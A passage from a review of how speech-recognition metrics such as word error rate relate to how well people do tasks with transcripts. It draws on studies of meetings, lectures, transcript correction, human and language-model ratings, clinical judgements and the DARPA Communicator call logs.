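| IBM | 15% | 0.84 |
| Google | 24% | 0.68 |

The recogniser with the lowest WER ranked only sixth on AUC. Deepgram got more than twice as many words wrong as Speechmatics, but its confidence scores identified errors better. A developer who chose by WER alone might not get the most useful confidence scores.

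Even the best scores were a poor guide to which words were wrong. Kuhn and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each transcript, which a developer couldn't do because it requires knowing the errors. On average, only about half of the words below the threshold were wrong, and about half of the wrong words were above it. Words that the recogniser left out had no score.

Modern recognisers also tend to be overconfident, which matters if people take the scores literally. In the bar example, a wrong drink wastes 60 seconds and a question takes 5, so a bartender who sees a score of 95% will serve the drink. If guesses with that score are right only 70% of the time, serving wastes an average of 18 seconds, and the bartender should have asked.

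### Small words that keep a conversation going

Developers often exclude words like "um" from WER, but these words can help people manage a conversation. For example, listeners say "mhm" to encourage a speaker to continue and "huh?" to ask for a repetition.

In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition for Conversational Speech*, Lopez, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared human and automatic transcripts of informal conversations. The automatic transcripts contained 33% fewer words in Dutch, 37% fewer in English and 57% fewer in German. Short conversational words and the broken-off beginnings of words that speakers corrected were conspicuously missing in all three languages. Shortened forms equivalent to "gonna" were also conspicuously missing in Dutch and German, though recognisers sometimes wrote them out in full.

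Lopez and colleagues didn't calculate WER or test whether anyone needed the missing words. A clerk reading a finished flight request probably doesn't need them, but a system that has to decide whether the caller has finished, or has understood the price, might. Written transcripts can also lose pauses. Wepner, in *When does it harm to be incomplete*, found that people coped with broken-off or restarted sentences when pauses accompanied them, which suggests that these sentences may be harder to follow in a transcript than in speech.

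### When using information doesn't help

A good metric should not necessarily reward confidence scores just because people use them, as Kuhn and colleagues' user trial shows. Thirty-six people corrected German transcripts with WERs of about 6% while listening to the recording once. Each worked without highlighting, with a balanced version that underlined about 4% of words, and with a version that underlined 13–21%.

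With the balanced underlining, the odds that people would change a word were 2.64 times as high for highlighted errors as for unhighlighted ones. Yet they removed 48% of the errors with this underlining and 47% with no highlighting, a difference that was not statistically significant. The underlining may have drawn their attention to some errors at the expense of others. With the heavier underlining, they removed 45%, and only four participants said they preferred it.

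The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Skantze's. Skantze's judges had only text, in which half the words were wrong. Kuhn and colleagues' participants had to keep up with the recording and could hear what the speaker had said, which is usually better evidence than a confidence score. Even if confidence scores don't help someone who can hear the speaker, they may well help a clerk who can't hear the caller.

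People can also fail to use information that would help them. Passonneau and colleagues' wizards generally found the right book when it was among the search results, but only one of the seven was good at noticing when it wasn't. All seven used the same kind of screen, so it probably contained clues that the other six missed. A metric based on the average wizard would give those clues little weight. Passonneau and colleagues studied the best wizard separately because they wanted a dialogue system to learn from the most skilful person.

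Their model predicted that wizard's choices partly from scores that the recogniser had calculated but the wizard never saw, such as how well the sound matched the recogniser's acoustic model. The wizard can't have used those scores, but they probably varied with something visible, such as how garbled the text looked. In the lens model, too, a cue can predict a person's judgments without the person using it.

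The most useful experiments therefore change what people can see and measure how well they do the task. When Loth and colleagues added early guesses, people relied on them but served fewer drinks correctly. Skantze also varied the information and measured performance, but the judges only had to find wrong words, not replace them. The study therefore doesn't show whether a clerk who suspects "Austin" is wrong could use a list of alternatives to recover "Boston".

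## Tasks done from automatic transcripts

In the dialogue experiments, people could ask about a garbled sentence or describe an object, such as a stapler, in another way. Someone reading the transcript of a recorded meeting can't ask the speakers what they said, so word error rate (WER) might predict success better here than in Schneider's map task, where it showed no clear relation to the results. The relation could still be weak, because readers can often play the recording instead and many tasks don't depend on every word.

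### Finding the decisions in a meeting

Favre and colleagues had participants play a new product manager at a company that makes remote controls. Three teams had each designed one, and participants had to find out what each team had decided in its final meeting, and why. The meetings lasted 32 to 48 minutes, but participants had 25 minutes for each. They could watch the video and read a summary of utterances taken from the transcript. Clicking on an utterance took them to that point in the video.

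The text came either from a correct transcript or from one of four recognisers, whose average word error rates were 26.8%, 28.2%, 38.9% and 49.2%. Each participant worked on one meeting with the correct transcript and two with different automatic ones. The results cover 98 people, about 16 for each automatic transcript of each meeting.

Two judges with correct transcripts and no time limit listed the decisions and the arguments for and against them. Markers compared each participant's notes with this list and calculated

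$$\text{H-score} = 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \beta - 2\gamma$$

where α₁ is the number of decisions the participant found, α₂ the number partly found, β the number of arguments found and γ the number of "decisions" in the notes that the team never made. Someone who found six decisions, partly found three, noted five arguments and invented one decision would score 12 + 3 + 5 − 2 = 18.

WER had no statistically significant effect on these scores. Favre and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.017 between the WER of each version of each meeting and the average score of the people who used it. This correlation is based on 15 points (three meetings in five versions), so its 95% confidence interval, by Fisher's transformation, is about −0.50 to 0.52. The study had far more participants than Schneider's, but its estimate of the correlation is hardly more precise.

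The equal-WER comparison mentioned earlier is between the recognisers with WERs of 26.8% and 28.2%, which had very different acoustic and language models. But Favre and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two, so it is unclear whether one was more useful than the other.

### Listening instead of reading

Favre and colleagues qualify the correlation by noting that participants differed in how good they were at finding decisions and in whether they mostly listened or read. They also report that the correct transcript did not always lead to better scores than the automatic ones. This is a problem for any transcript metric, not just WER, because a measure of transcript quality can't predict how well people will do if they do no better with a perfect transcript than with one in which half the words are wrong.

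The video may explain this. In 25 minutes, participants could have listened to 52% to 78% of a meeting without reading anything. They may have used the summary mainly to find places in the recording, and even a garbled utterance can help with that.

In *ASR Satisficing*, Stark, Whittaker and Hirschberg recorded how people switch between reading and listening. Eight people worked with broadcast news stories whose transcripts had 100%, 84%, 69% or 50% of the words right. They either judged which of five stories best matched a query or summarised a story. They abandoned the transcript in 5 of 32 tasks when it was 100% or 84% accurate, compared with 23 of 32 when it was 69% or 50% accurate. With the more accurate transcripts, they also played less of the recording (38 seconds against 52) and finished sooner (335 seconds against 390), although they saved time only when judging relevance. The quality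 of their answers did not differ significantly.

So people with a bad transcript may do just as well but take longer, as in some of the dialogue experiments. Favre and colleagues' participants had only 25 minutes, however, so any extra listening should have made them miss some decisions. The video plausibly explains the missing effect, but a researcher would have to repeat the experiment with the sound off to test this.

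### A metric trained on people's results

Favre and colleagues also built a replacement for WER. They wanted to predict how people would do with a new recogniser without running the experiment again. For each utterance that bore on a decision, they trained a program called a classifier to predict whether a given participant had found that decision. The classifier used several kinds of information:

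- who the participant was, which meeting and decision were involved, and whether the utterance appeared in the summary
- how the transcript differed from the correct one, including separate WERs for topic words and for common words such as "the"
- how unusual the grammar of the transcript was
- signs that someone was announcing a decision, such as "should"
- how important the utterance seemed, judged partly by its length and the speaker's pitch

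To simulate a new recogniser, the classifier was trained on four of the five transcript versions and tested on the fifth. It was much better at predicting which decisions people found than a classifier that used only word error rate (WER).

However, much of that success has little to do with the recogniser. The most useful information was the first kind, mainly the identity of the participant, meeting and decision. Suppose that 80% of people find each decision in one half of the set and 20% find each decision in the other half, whichever transcript they use. A program that always predicts "found" for the first half and "missed" for the second will be right 80% of the time without using the transcripts. But its predictions will be the same for every recogniser, so they can't help anyone choose between recognisers.

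The classifier could learn such patterns because the meetings in the held-out transcript version were also in its training data. That data included other people's results on the same decisions, and usually the same person's results from another meeting. The classifier that used only WER had none of this information.

The metric still beat WER alone when Favre and colleagues removed the identities. But it could use measures of each utterance's importance, and they note that some of these, such as length, depend little on the transcript. Removing the various WERs made little difference. A fairer comparison would give both classifiers everything that stays the same from one recogniser to the next, and then measure how much the transcript adds. A developer would also need to know whether the metric ranks recognisers in the right order, which predicting individual decisions well doesn't establish.

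Favre and colleagues also leave unsolved how to transfer the metric to another task. The classifier learns that particular decisions are hard to find, which does not help with a lecture, or even with a new meeting about remote controls. Some of the other information might carry over, but their test held out only transcripts, not tasks. A developer with a new task might therefore need to run another experiment with people, which is the expense the metric was meant to avoid.

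### Lectures and videos

WER did matter when people answered questions about recorded lectures. Munteanu, Baecker and colleagues (2006), in *The effect of speech recognition accuracy rates on the usefulness and usability*, tested 48 people with perfect transcripts, transcripts with WERs of 25% and 45%, and no transcript. Performance and users' opinions of the system both declined roughly linearly as WER rose. Users judged transcripts with a WER of 45% unsatisfactory and thought that those at 25% or below would be useful. The decline is clear, but three error rates are too few to show whether it is linear or slightly curved.

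The two studies covered almost the same range of WERs, so the range can't explain why Favre and colleagues found no effect and the other study did. Access to the recording probably can't explain it alone either, because the people who answered questions without a transcript could almost certainly play the lecture.

The source of the errors may explain the difference. Munteanu and colleagues tuned one recogniser to different WERs, so the pattern of errors may have stayed much the same as their number grew. Favre and colleagues compared recognisers of different designs, where Prentice's condition is more likely to fail. But the source of the errors can't explain why a perfect transcript, which has none, sometimes failed to help in the meeting study.

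The tasks also differed. The answer to a question about a lecture may depend on one sentence, whereas a team choosing a material for a remote control will probably mention the material many times. Transcription errors would therefore matter less in the meeting task, although neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

Pan and colleagues had students watch each clip once, and the students could not go back to check the transcript when the questions came up. In the experiment described earlier, students did significantly worse with transcripts at 20% WER than with perfect ones. In a second experiment with 24 new students, transcripts at 10% WER improved comprehension significantly over having no transcript, but students still did better with perfect ones. In a pilot at 35% WER, six students did worse than with no transcript, and half of them said the errors were so distracting that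 they got in the way.

At 20% WER, the transcripts seemed to help more with questions about the gist than with those about details, which depend more on exact words. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.259) and did not appear at 10% WER.

### Correcting a transcript

Someone who corrects an automatic transcript needs every word to be right. The work is mostly replacing wrong words, adding missing ones and deleting extra ones, which are the operations that WER counts. Correction is therefore the task on which WER is most likely to predict human performance.

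Gaur (2015), in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, recruited 160 people online to transcribe one-minute clips from TED talks. One group of 16 typed from scratch, and nine other groups of 16 corrected automatic transcripts with word error rates (WERs) between 15% and 55%. Gaur varied WER by changing how many possible transcripts the recogniser searched, so the transcripts contained errors made by a real recogniser. Correcting was faster than typing from scratch only when WER was below about 30%.

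A simple model shows where such a threshold comes from. Let *T* be the time it takes to type a clip from scratch, *L* the time to check a transcript that has no errors, *N* the number of words and *c* the time each correction takes. Correcting then takes *L* + *cN* × WER, which is less than *T* when

$$\text{WER} < \frac{T-L}{cN}$$

Suppose a clip has 150 words and takes 240 seconds to type or 105 seconds to check, which leaves 135 seconds for corrections. If each correction takes 3 seconds, the threshold is 135/450 = 30%. If a better editing screen cuts that to 2 seconds, the threshold rises to 45%. So a developer can't assume that 30% will hold for other editors or software.

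The times rose with WER up to about 45% and then fell, because people gave up on the worst transcripts. Above 50% WER, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the text and started again, compared with 7.1% below 30%. Between 30% and 45%, most people kept correcting even though typing from scratch would have been quicker. Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016), in a paper with the same title, reported a follow-up in which 16 people each saw transcripts of varying quality. Seeing good transcripts made people less willing to abandon bad ones, so how long a transcript takes to correct depends partly on which others the person has seen.

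The time saved at low WERs may also be somewhat overstated. Gaur accepted a finished transcript if its WER was below 10%. A worker who started with a transcript at 15% could pass after correcting just over a third of the errors, while a worker with a blank page had to type nearly everything. Another reason to measure time and accuracy together is that showing people a recogniser's text biases the transcripts they produce, as Levit, Huang and colleagues warn in *Don’t Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*.

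Other studies of correction mostly agree that good transcripts save time, but they differ on how accurate the transcripts must be. Valor Miró, Spencer and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating intelligent interfaces for post-editing automatic transcriptions of online video lectures*, had 20 lecturers correct transcripts of their own videos. The recogniser got about four words in five right, and correcting took 54% of the time that typing from scratch would have taken. In *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation*, moderators of an Indian voice forum saved much less, about 57 seconds on recordings that took an average of 339 seconds to transcribe in full. They found the transcripts useful only when no more than 10–15% of the words were wrong, partly because they had to pause the recording to make each change.

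The one exception is *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, in which Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger inserted errors at a rate of 33% while people entered set phrases by voice. They found no significant effect on participants' performance, but interviews suggested that the choice of phrases may have been the reason.

### Every word, or one particular word

WER suits correction because every error adds work. Some other tasks depend just as much on exact wording, but only that of one phrase. In *Multimedia Retrieval in MultiMatch*, Carmichael, Clough and colleagues asked ten employees of a Dutch broadcasting archive to find the point in a video where someone said a particular word or name. For each search, five used an automatic transcript and the other five used the archive's usual catalogue, which had no transcripts. The recogniser had transcribed "decoratie" (decoration) correctly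 and "Maria Callas" incorrectly.

| Search term | Transcript | Average time | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "decoratie" | Correct at this word | 17.6 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| "decoratie" | None | 43.5 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| "Maria Callas" | Wrong at this name | 77.2 seconds | 4 of 5 |
| "Maria Callas" | None | 58.3 seconds | 1 of 5 |

The wrong transcript was worse than none because the staff trusted it. When the name didn't appear, they didn't listen through the video systematically, which they normally did when they had no transcript. Two searches by five people each can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a transcript's overall WER is a poor guide to whether a search for one name will succeed, since the search would have failed even if the rest of the transcript had been perfect.

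Recognition errors do less harm to a task when the speaker repeats the important information, because each mention gives the reader another chance to catch it. If a recogniser gets each mention of a word wrong 40% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will miss all three of three mentions only 6.4% of the time. In *Perspectives on Information Retrieval and Speech*, Allan proposed repetition as one reason why search engines cope well with errors, along with related words that provide context.

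Transcripts with errors may still be good enough for people who only need to know what a recording is about. Spina, Trippas and colleagues had online workers listen to short spoken summaries of podcasts and judge whether each podcast was relevant to a query. Summaries taken from automatic transcripts with significant errors were about as useful as those taken from correct transcripts. *Clearing the Transcription Hurdle in Dialect Corpus Building* describes a word error rate of 32–33% as satisfactory for making a broadcast archive searchable, but too high for research on the language itself.

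Repetition helps much less when the errors are not independent. A recogniser without "Callas" in its vocabulary will get the name wrong every time, just as Schneider's recogniser never produced "Tacker". People reading the transcript of a recording can't ask the speaker to rephrase, so they have to notice that something is wrong and go back to the audio.

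## Human ratings of transcript quality

Experiments on human task performance take a lot of time. Favre and colleagues' meeting study took about 120 hours of participants' time and produced only 15 average scores to correlate with word error rate (WER). The most common substitute is to show people transcripts, ask them which is better or how serious an error is, and recommend the metric that agrees with their answers most often.

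### Choosing the better of two transcripts

In *HATS* (2023), Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues describe a public dataset of such judgements in French. They paired each of 1,000 correct transcripts of radio and television speech with faulty transcripts from two recognisers. Each of 143 volunteers read 50 of these sets and picked the better of the two faulty transcripts in each. The volunteers decided for themselves what "better" meant, and could not declare a tie. At least seven people judged each pair.

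The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, including many with equal WERs and many on which two metrics disagreed. The volunteers were unanimous on only 371 pairs. The table shows how often each metric gave the better score to the transcript that people preferred, and how often it gave both the same score. The last three rows show semantic metrics, which use a language model to estimate how much the meaning has changed.

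| Metric | Unanimous pairs: agreed | Tied | All pairs: agreed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors (WER) | 63% | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Character errors | 77% | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Speech-sound errors | 80% | 14% | 64% | 17% |
| BERTScore, best version | 84% | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| SemDist, best version | 90% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| SemDist, worst version | 65% | 0% | 59% | 0% |

The two SemDist rows differ only in the language model behind them, so a semantic metric can do worse than simply counting wrong characters.

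The ranking also depends on how one treats ties. Bañeras Roux and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowers WER's score because they had deliberately included pairs with equal WERs. If ties were broken at random, WER would agree with the unanimous volunteers about 75% of the time instead of 63%. Speech-sound errors would reach 87%, close to the best semantic metric's 90%, and on all 1,000 pairs the two would be nearly equal, at 72.5% and 73%.

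Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, ran a similar study in English with 119 people, using audiobook recordings and randomly drawn pairs. When all raters preferred the same transcript, WER matched their choice 75% of the time and character error rate matched it 86% of the time. The best semantic metric was not significantly better than character error rate (p = 0.243), and they recommend reporting character error rate by default.

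Character error rate has matched people's choices between transcripts better than word error rate (WER) in two languages. But both studies showed participants the correct transcript in writing, so participants may partly have been comparing spellings. HATS suggests repeating its study with the recording in place of the correct transcript.

A metric's mistakes can average out over many sentences. Suppose people prefer recogniser A's transcript for 600 of 1,000 sentences, and a metric agrees with them on 75% of sentences, whichever recogniser they prefer. The metric will score A better on about 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of sentences. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that it will score A better on more than half of the sentences.

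Mistakes that consistently favour one recogniser don't average out like this, and they matter most when recognisers perform similarly. Two of Sharma and colleagues' recognisers had word error rates of 3.10% and 3.28%, but character error rates of 1.26% and 0.97%, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which metric they used.

### Language models in place of volunteers

In *Évaluation de la reconnaissance automatique de la parole par les grands modèles*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the HATS choices to language models. Each model saw one worked example, explained its reasoning and then picked a transcript. On the unanimous pairs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the volunteers 94% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B, an openly available model, 92%, compared with 63% for WER. The smallest model tested agreed on 50% of these pairs, the rate expected from random guessing. On all 1,000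 pairs, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B agreed with the majority 79% and 78% of the time, respectively.

The 63% for WER again counts ties as failures, but WER is still far behind the best models when ties are split evenly. The best models could therefore save researchers from recruiting volunteers for similar comparisons, but their agreement with the volunteers is not further evidence that the volunteers picked the more useful transcript.

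### How a semantic distance works

Semantic metrics use embeddings, lists of numbers with which a language model represents words in context. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. To compare two embeddings, a program can calculate their cosine distance, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

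SemDist averages the embeddings across a sentence and compares the result with the same average for the correct sentence. This averaging makes the score depend on sentence length, so Rugayan, Salvi and Svendsen (2023) tested an alternative called Aligned Semantic Distance (ASD) in *Perceptual and Task-Oriented Assessment of a Semantic Metric for ASR Evaluation*.

To calculate ASD, a program splits both transcripts into words or parts of words and gets an embedding for each. It then lines up the two sequences in whichever way gives the smallest total distance, and divides that total by the number of pieces in the reference, *N*:

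$$\text{ASD} = \frac{1}{N}\,\min_{\varphi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\varphi} d(r_i, h_j)$$

Here $r_i$ and $h_j$ are the embeddings from the reference and the recogniser's transcript, and φ is a way of lining them up.

Suppose a caller says "Fly to Boston". One recogniser returns "Fly the Boston" and another returns "Fly to Austin", so both have a WER of 33%. If the distances for the three words are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03 in the first transcript, its ASD is their mean, 0.05. If they are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25 in the second, its ASD is 0.10. (Correct words also have small distances because embeddings depend on the surrounding words.) ASD is then higher for the transcript with the wrong city, which is the worse error.

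But a language model may give Boston and Austin similar embeddings, because both are American cities and appear in similar sentences. If the distance between them is only 0.07, the second transcript's ASD falls to 0.04, and it scores better than the harmless transcript even though its error would send the caller to Texas.

Rugayan and colleagues first compared ASD with ratings from 40 Norwegian speakers, who checked 30 automatic transcripts against the correct text and scored them from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The scores correlated at −0.60 with WER and at −0.65 to −0.70 with ASD, depending on the language model and which of its layers supplied the embeddings. The improvement is modest, and all 1,200 ratings concern the same 30 transcripts.

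They also tested ASD on two tasks, although software did them. One was to label names and the other to classify sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They altered correct transcripts by inserting the Norwegian word for "and" or putting it in place of other words, so that each version had the same average WER (7.4%) as the real recogniser's output but a different ASD. Higher task scores are better:

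| Transcripts | ASD | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" inserted at random | 0.051 | 0.944 | 0.957 |
| Real recogniser | 0.066 | 0.878 | 0.938 |
| Random words replaced | 0.080 | 0.893 | 0.898 |
| Names replaced first | 0.093 | 0.704 | 0.926 |

WER could not predict any of these differences. ASD did better, but it put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order on each task. Replacing random words gave a worse ASD than the real recogniser's errors. The software still labelled names slightly better in the transcripts with random replacements, because most of the replaced words were not names. A single distance cannot reflect that the same error may ruin one task without affecting another.

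Despite such alternatives, WER remains the standard. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports an informal survey of 305 speech recognition papers from 2023 to 2025, of which 180 used WER alone. One reason may be that developers can't tell from an ASD of 0.08 how many words need fixing. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by counting the fewest corrections needed to bring SemDist down to an acceptable level. Agreement with unanimous HATS volunteers fell from 89% for SemDist itself to 68% for the number of corrected words and 79% for the number of corrected characters, even though the team had chosen the acceptable level to maximise agreement.

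### Asking clinicians about the consequences

Volunteers who pick the better transcript may have no particular use in mind. For *WER is Unaware* (2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues instead asked two ophthalmologists to assess automatic transcripts of 298 patient utterances. Some utterances came from an automated telephone service that checks on people after cataract surgery, and the rest from mock general practice consultations. The clinicians saw the correct and automatic transcripts, along with the preceding conversation. They judged whether reading only the automatic transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

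The raters gave the same answer in 79% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.54. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

WER was only weakly related to the final labels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.21. Tau is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, but it can't reach 1 here because the labels have only three levels. The best of 28 metrics had a tau of 0.42 in absolute value. That metric uses a small language model to check whether the two versions of the transcript imply each other.

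All 28 metrics scored a transcript with a dangerous error better than one whose errors had no clinical impact. In the first, a doctor asked a patient who was short of breath about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient replied, "Not throat, but I can [...] feel something in the lips", and the recogniser turned "not throat" into "not so". The clinicians considered this significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom, but the word error rate (WER) was only 12%. The second transcript, in which "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", had a WER of 33%.

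Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and added some with many errors, so the average WER was about 50%. The correlation could be quite different across ordinary calls.

They also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the same judgements. They used 248 of the cases to improve its instructions, then tested it on the other 50. It matched the final label in 90% of them (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), compared with 94% for one clinician's original answers and 80% for the other's. Those two clinicians also produced the final labels, so the test measures how well the model reproduces their views. Other doctors might disagree with them, especially about general practice, which supplied 175 of the 298 cases and is neither clinician's field.

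Lu and colleagues use a language model's judgements to train a much smaller program. The language model classifies errors by whether they change only the wording, the listener's interpretation, or the final outcome. The smaller program learns to predict a score that depends mainly on the worst error. It takes little compute to run and always gives the same transcript the same score, but it was trained on a language model's predictions of what the errors would lead to.

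### Are ratings evidence about use?

Favre and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that judgements of a transcript's accuracy are not ecologically valid, because the people making them are not using the transcript for anything. One of their examples is the metric in *Predicting human perceived accuracy of ASR systems* (Mishra, Ljolje and Gilbert, 2011), which gives more weight to the errors that people judge more harshly. On this view, even if a metric closely matches such judgements, there is no reason to expect people to do better with the transcripts it scores highly.

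Raters usually know what the speaker said, but a booking clerk who has only the transcript does not. *A Metric for Evaluating Speech Recognizer Output based on Human-Perception Model* (Itoh, Kurata and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence of how much this matters. Five people rated automatic transcripts of Japanese business messages, first by reading them and again after hearing the recordings. Of the 240 ratings, 130 changed. Raters at first found the transcript understandable without special effort in 122 cases, but in 11 of these they decided after listening that errors had significantly changed the meaning, or worse. The wording of the scale also changed between the two ratings, which may account for some of the difference.

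Itoh and colleagues then trained a program on these ratings, using features such as the longest run of wrong characters. Its predictions correlated with the first ratings at 0.715, compared with 0.456 for the character error rate and 0.765 between human raters. Researchers could already imitate raters fairly well in 2015, but it is much less clear what a developer can learn about performance from a good imitation.

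Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.70 with ratings, as the best version of ASD did, and ratings have a correlation of 0.60 with how well people do a task. The correlation between the metric and performance must then lie within

$$0.70 \times 0.60 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.60^2)}$$

or between about −0.15 and 0.99. The metric might predict performance almost perfectly or not at all.

Ratings do have practical advantages. The HATS volunteers needed about 15 minutes each, and their total of 36 hours was less than a third of the time that participants spent on the meetings. Researchers can also reuse the answers, as Bañeras-Roux and colleagues did when they tested language models that did not exist when the volunteers answered.

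The case for ratings is strongest when the rater is also the end user, as with captions. Favre and colleagues argue that transcripts are no longer an end in themselves, but they make an exception for people with hearing loss. A deaf viewer's opinion of a caption is direct evidence of whether that viewer finds it acceptable, and acceptability matters to a broadcaster whether or not it predicts comprehension.

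Kafle and Huenerfauth used both comprehension answers and ratings as evidence for their caption metric. It scores a substituted word by how hard the correct word is to guess from context and how much the two words differ in meaning. They set the weights, 0.65 and 0.35, using the answers 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people had given to comprehension questions in an earlier study. In the equal-WER comparison described earlier, a different group rated the captions with better metric scores a median of 2.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. But the comprehension questions and the ratings concerned different texts, so the results don't show whether people understood the captions they rated higher. The raters also saw the correct text above the captions, which viewers normally don't.

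To settle the dispute, researchers need ratings and task results for the same transcripts, preferably from different people, so that nobody does the task already knowing what the speaker said. Sharma and colleagues suggest studying how preferences, metrics and task performance are related. With Ellis and colleagues' material, for example, one group of clinicians could decide which patients need an urgent appointment using only the automatic transcripts, a second group could do the same using correct transcripts, and a third could rate the errors. If the errors rated as significant were the ones that changed decisions, hospitals could use ratings to compare recognisers for this task. If clinicians reading "not so" arranged to call the patient back, the errors would lead to extra calls, and the ratings would overstate the harm.

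## Records of working dialogue systems

A company that runs a dialogue system can log the audio, the recogniser's transcript and the result of every call. These logs contain far more dialogues than the experiments with human readers. But a program reads the transcript instead of a clerk, so the logs show how callers fare with a particular system, not how well a person could have used its transcripts. The error rates also depend on who calls, from where and about what, because no experimenter sets them.

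### Weighing success against time

In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two systems that gave Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm details with a yes or no, while the other included the details in its next question. The first system succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino couldn't tell which difference mattered more.

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, describe a method for settling such questions, called PARADISE (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation). Callers attempt set tasks and then fill in a questionnaire, which gives a score for user satisfaction. The researcher also measures how well each task went and what it cost in time, turns or repairs, then fits a regression that predicts satisfaction from these measures. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation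 Framework*, write the result as

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here κ is task success, the $c_i$ are the costs, and α and the $w_i$ are the weights that the regression estimates. *N* subtracts the mean of each measure and divides by its standard deviation, so that a weight on seconds is comparable with a weight on turns. Task success is a kappa coefficient:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

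*P(A)* is the share of details, such as the departure city, that were correct, and *P(E)* is the share that would be correct by chance. In an example from Walker and colleagues, *P(A)* is 79.5% and *P(E)* is 7.9%, so κ is 0.777.

Word error rate (WER) can be one of the costs, but a small weight for it is poor evidence that errors are harmless, because time may account for much of their effect, as in Skantze's regression.

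Satisfaction is also an imperfect criterion, because callers may not know whether they succeeded. In Williams and Young's dialogues with a simulated speech recogniser, users' belief about how well they had done the task explained 52% of the variation in satisfaction, while actual success and the number of turns together explained only 24%.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights carry over from one system to another. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) found that PARADISE models generalised well across two systems. But Hajdinjak and Mihelič ran two experiments with a weather service, and the resulting equations had no predictor in common. A person did the speech understanding in both experiments, which removed most recognition errors. Those errors are usually among the strongest predictors, so they may be what different systems have in common.

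### The Communicator calls

The best records come from Communicator, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which research groups built telephone systems for planning trips. *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data* (Sanders, Le and Garofolo, 2002) analysed calls that paid users made to eight of these systems. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) reported further analyses.

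| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 81 | about 290 |
| Calls analysed | 533 | about 1,200 |
| Systems per caller | several, usually one call each | one, used repeatedly |
| Median WER | 24.2% | 17.3% |
| Variation in task completion that WER explained (R²) | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Change in completion per 10 points of WER | −9.1 points | −6.7 points |

Annotators judged from each call's records whether the caller had completed the task. Completion fell in a roughly straight line as WER rose, although few calls had a WER above 75%. Sanders and colleagues had expected completion to collapse beyond some level of WER. In Williams and Young's experiment, completion held steady up to a WER of 32% but had dropped sharply by the time WER reached 63%. Sanders and colleagues pooled eight systems, which may explain their straight line. If each system failed abruptly but at a different WER, the average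 would still fall gradually.

Sanders and Le's R² values of 0.12 and 0.11 correspond to correlations of −0.35 and −0.33 between WER and task completion. Favre and colleagues later overstated this finding as "a high correlation". Their description may come from Sanders and Le's graphs of averages for each type of trip, which do suggest a strong relation, but Sanders and Le point out that the relation is much weaker across single calls.

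However, WER can have a large effect on completion even when R² is low. In 2001 the standard deviation of WER was 21.3 points. At 0.67 points of completion per point of WER, a difference of one standard deviation changes the chance of success by about 14 points. The correlation is still low because each call either succeeds or fails. If three-quarters of calls succeed, the standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 43 points, and the correlation is 14/43, or 0.33. It would be 0.33 even if only WER affected a call's chance of success.

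The low R² alone doesn't support Sanders and Le's conclusion that other factors must matter a great deal. They raised R² to 0.23 by adding two questionnaire items, mainly the one about whether the system had behaved as the caller expected. But callers answered after the call, and people who have just booked a trip are more likely to say that the system worked as expected.

The shallower slope in 2001 is also hard to interpret. Sanders and colleagues attributed it to developers finding better ways to recover from errors. But between WERs of 2% and 55% the two slopes were almost the same, at 8.8 and 8.1 points of completion per 10 points of WER, so most of the change came from calls with very high WERs. More calls did succeed in 2001 at the same WER, but part of that improvement could have come from practice, since callers in 2001 used one system repeatedly, while every call in 2000 was the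 caller's first to that system.

Sanders and colleagues found only a weak relation between word error rate (WER) and callers' satisfaction in 2001. They measured satisfaction by how strongly callers agreed, on a five-point scale, that they would like to use the system regularly. Across 786 calls with some errors but a WER of at most 40%, R² was 0.012, and satisfaction fell by 0.18 points for each 10-percentage-point rise in WER. The relation was stronger in 2000.

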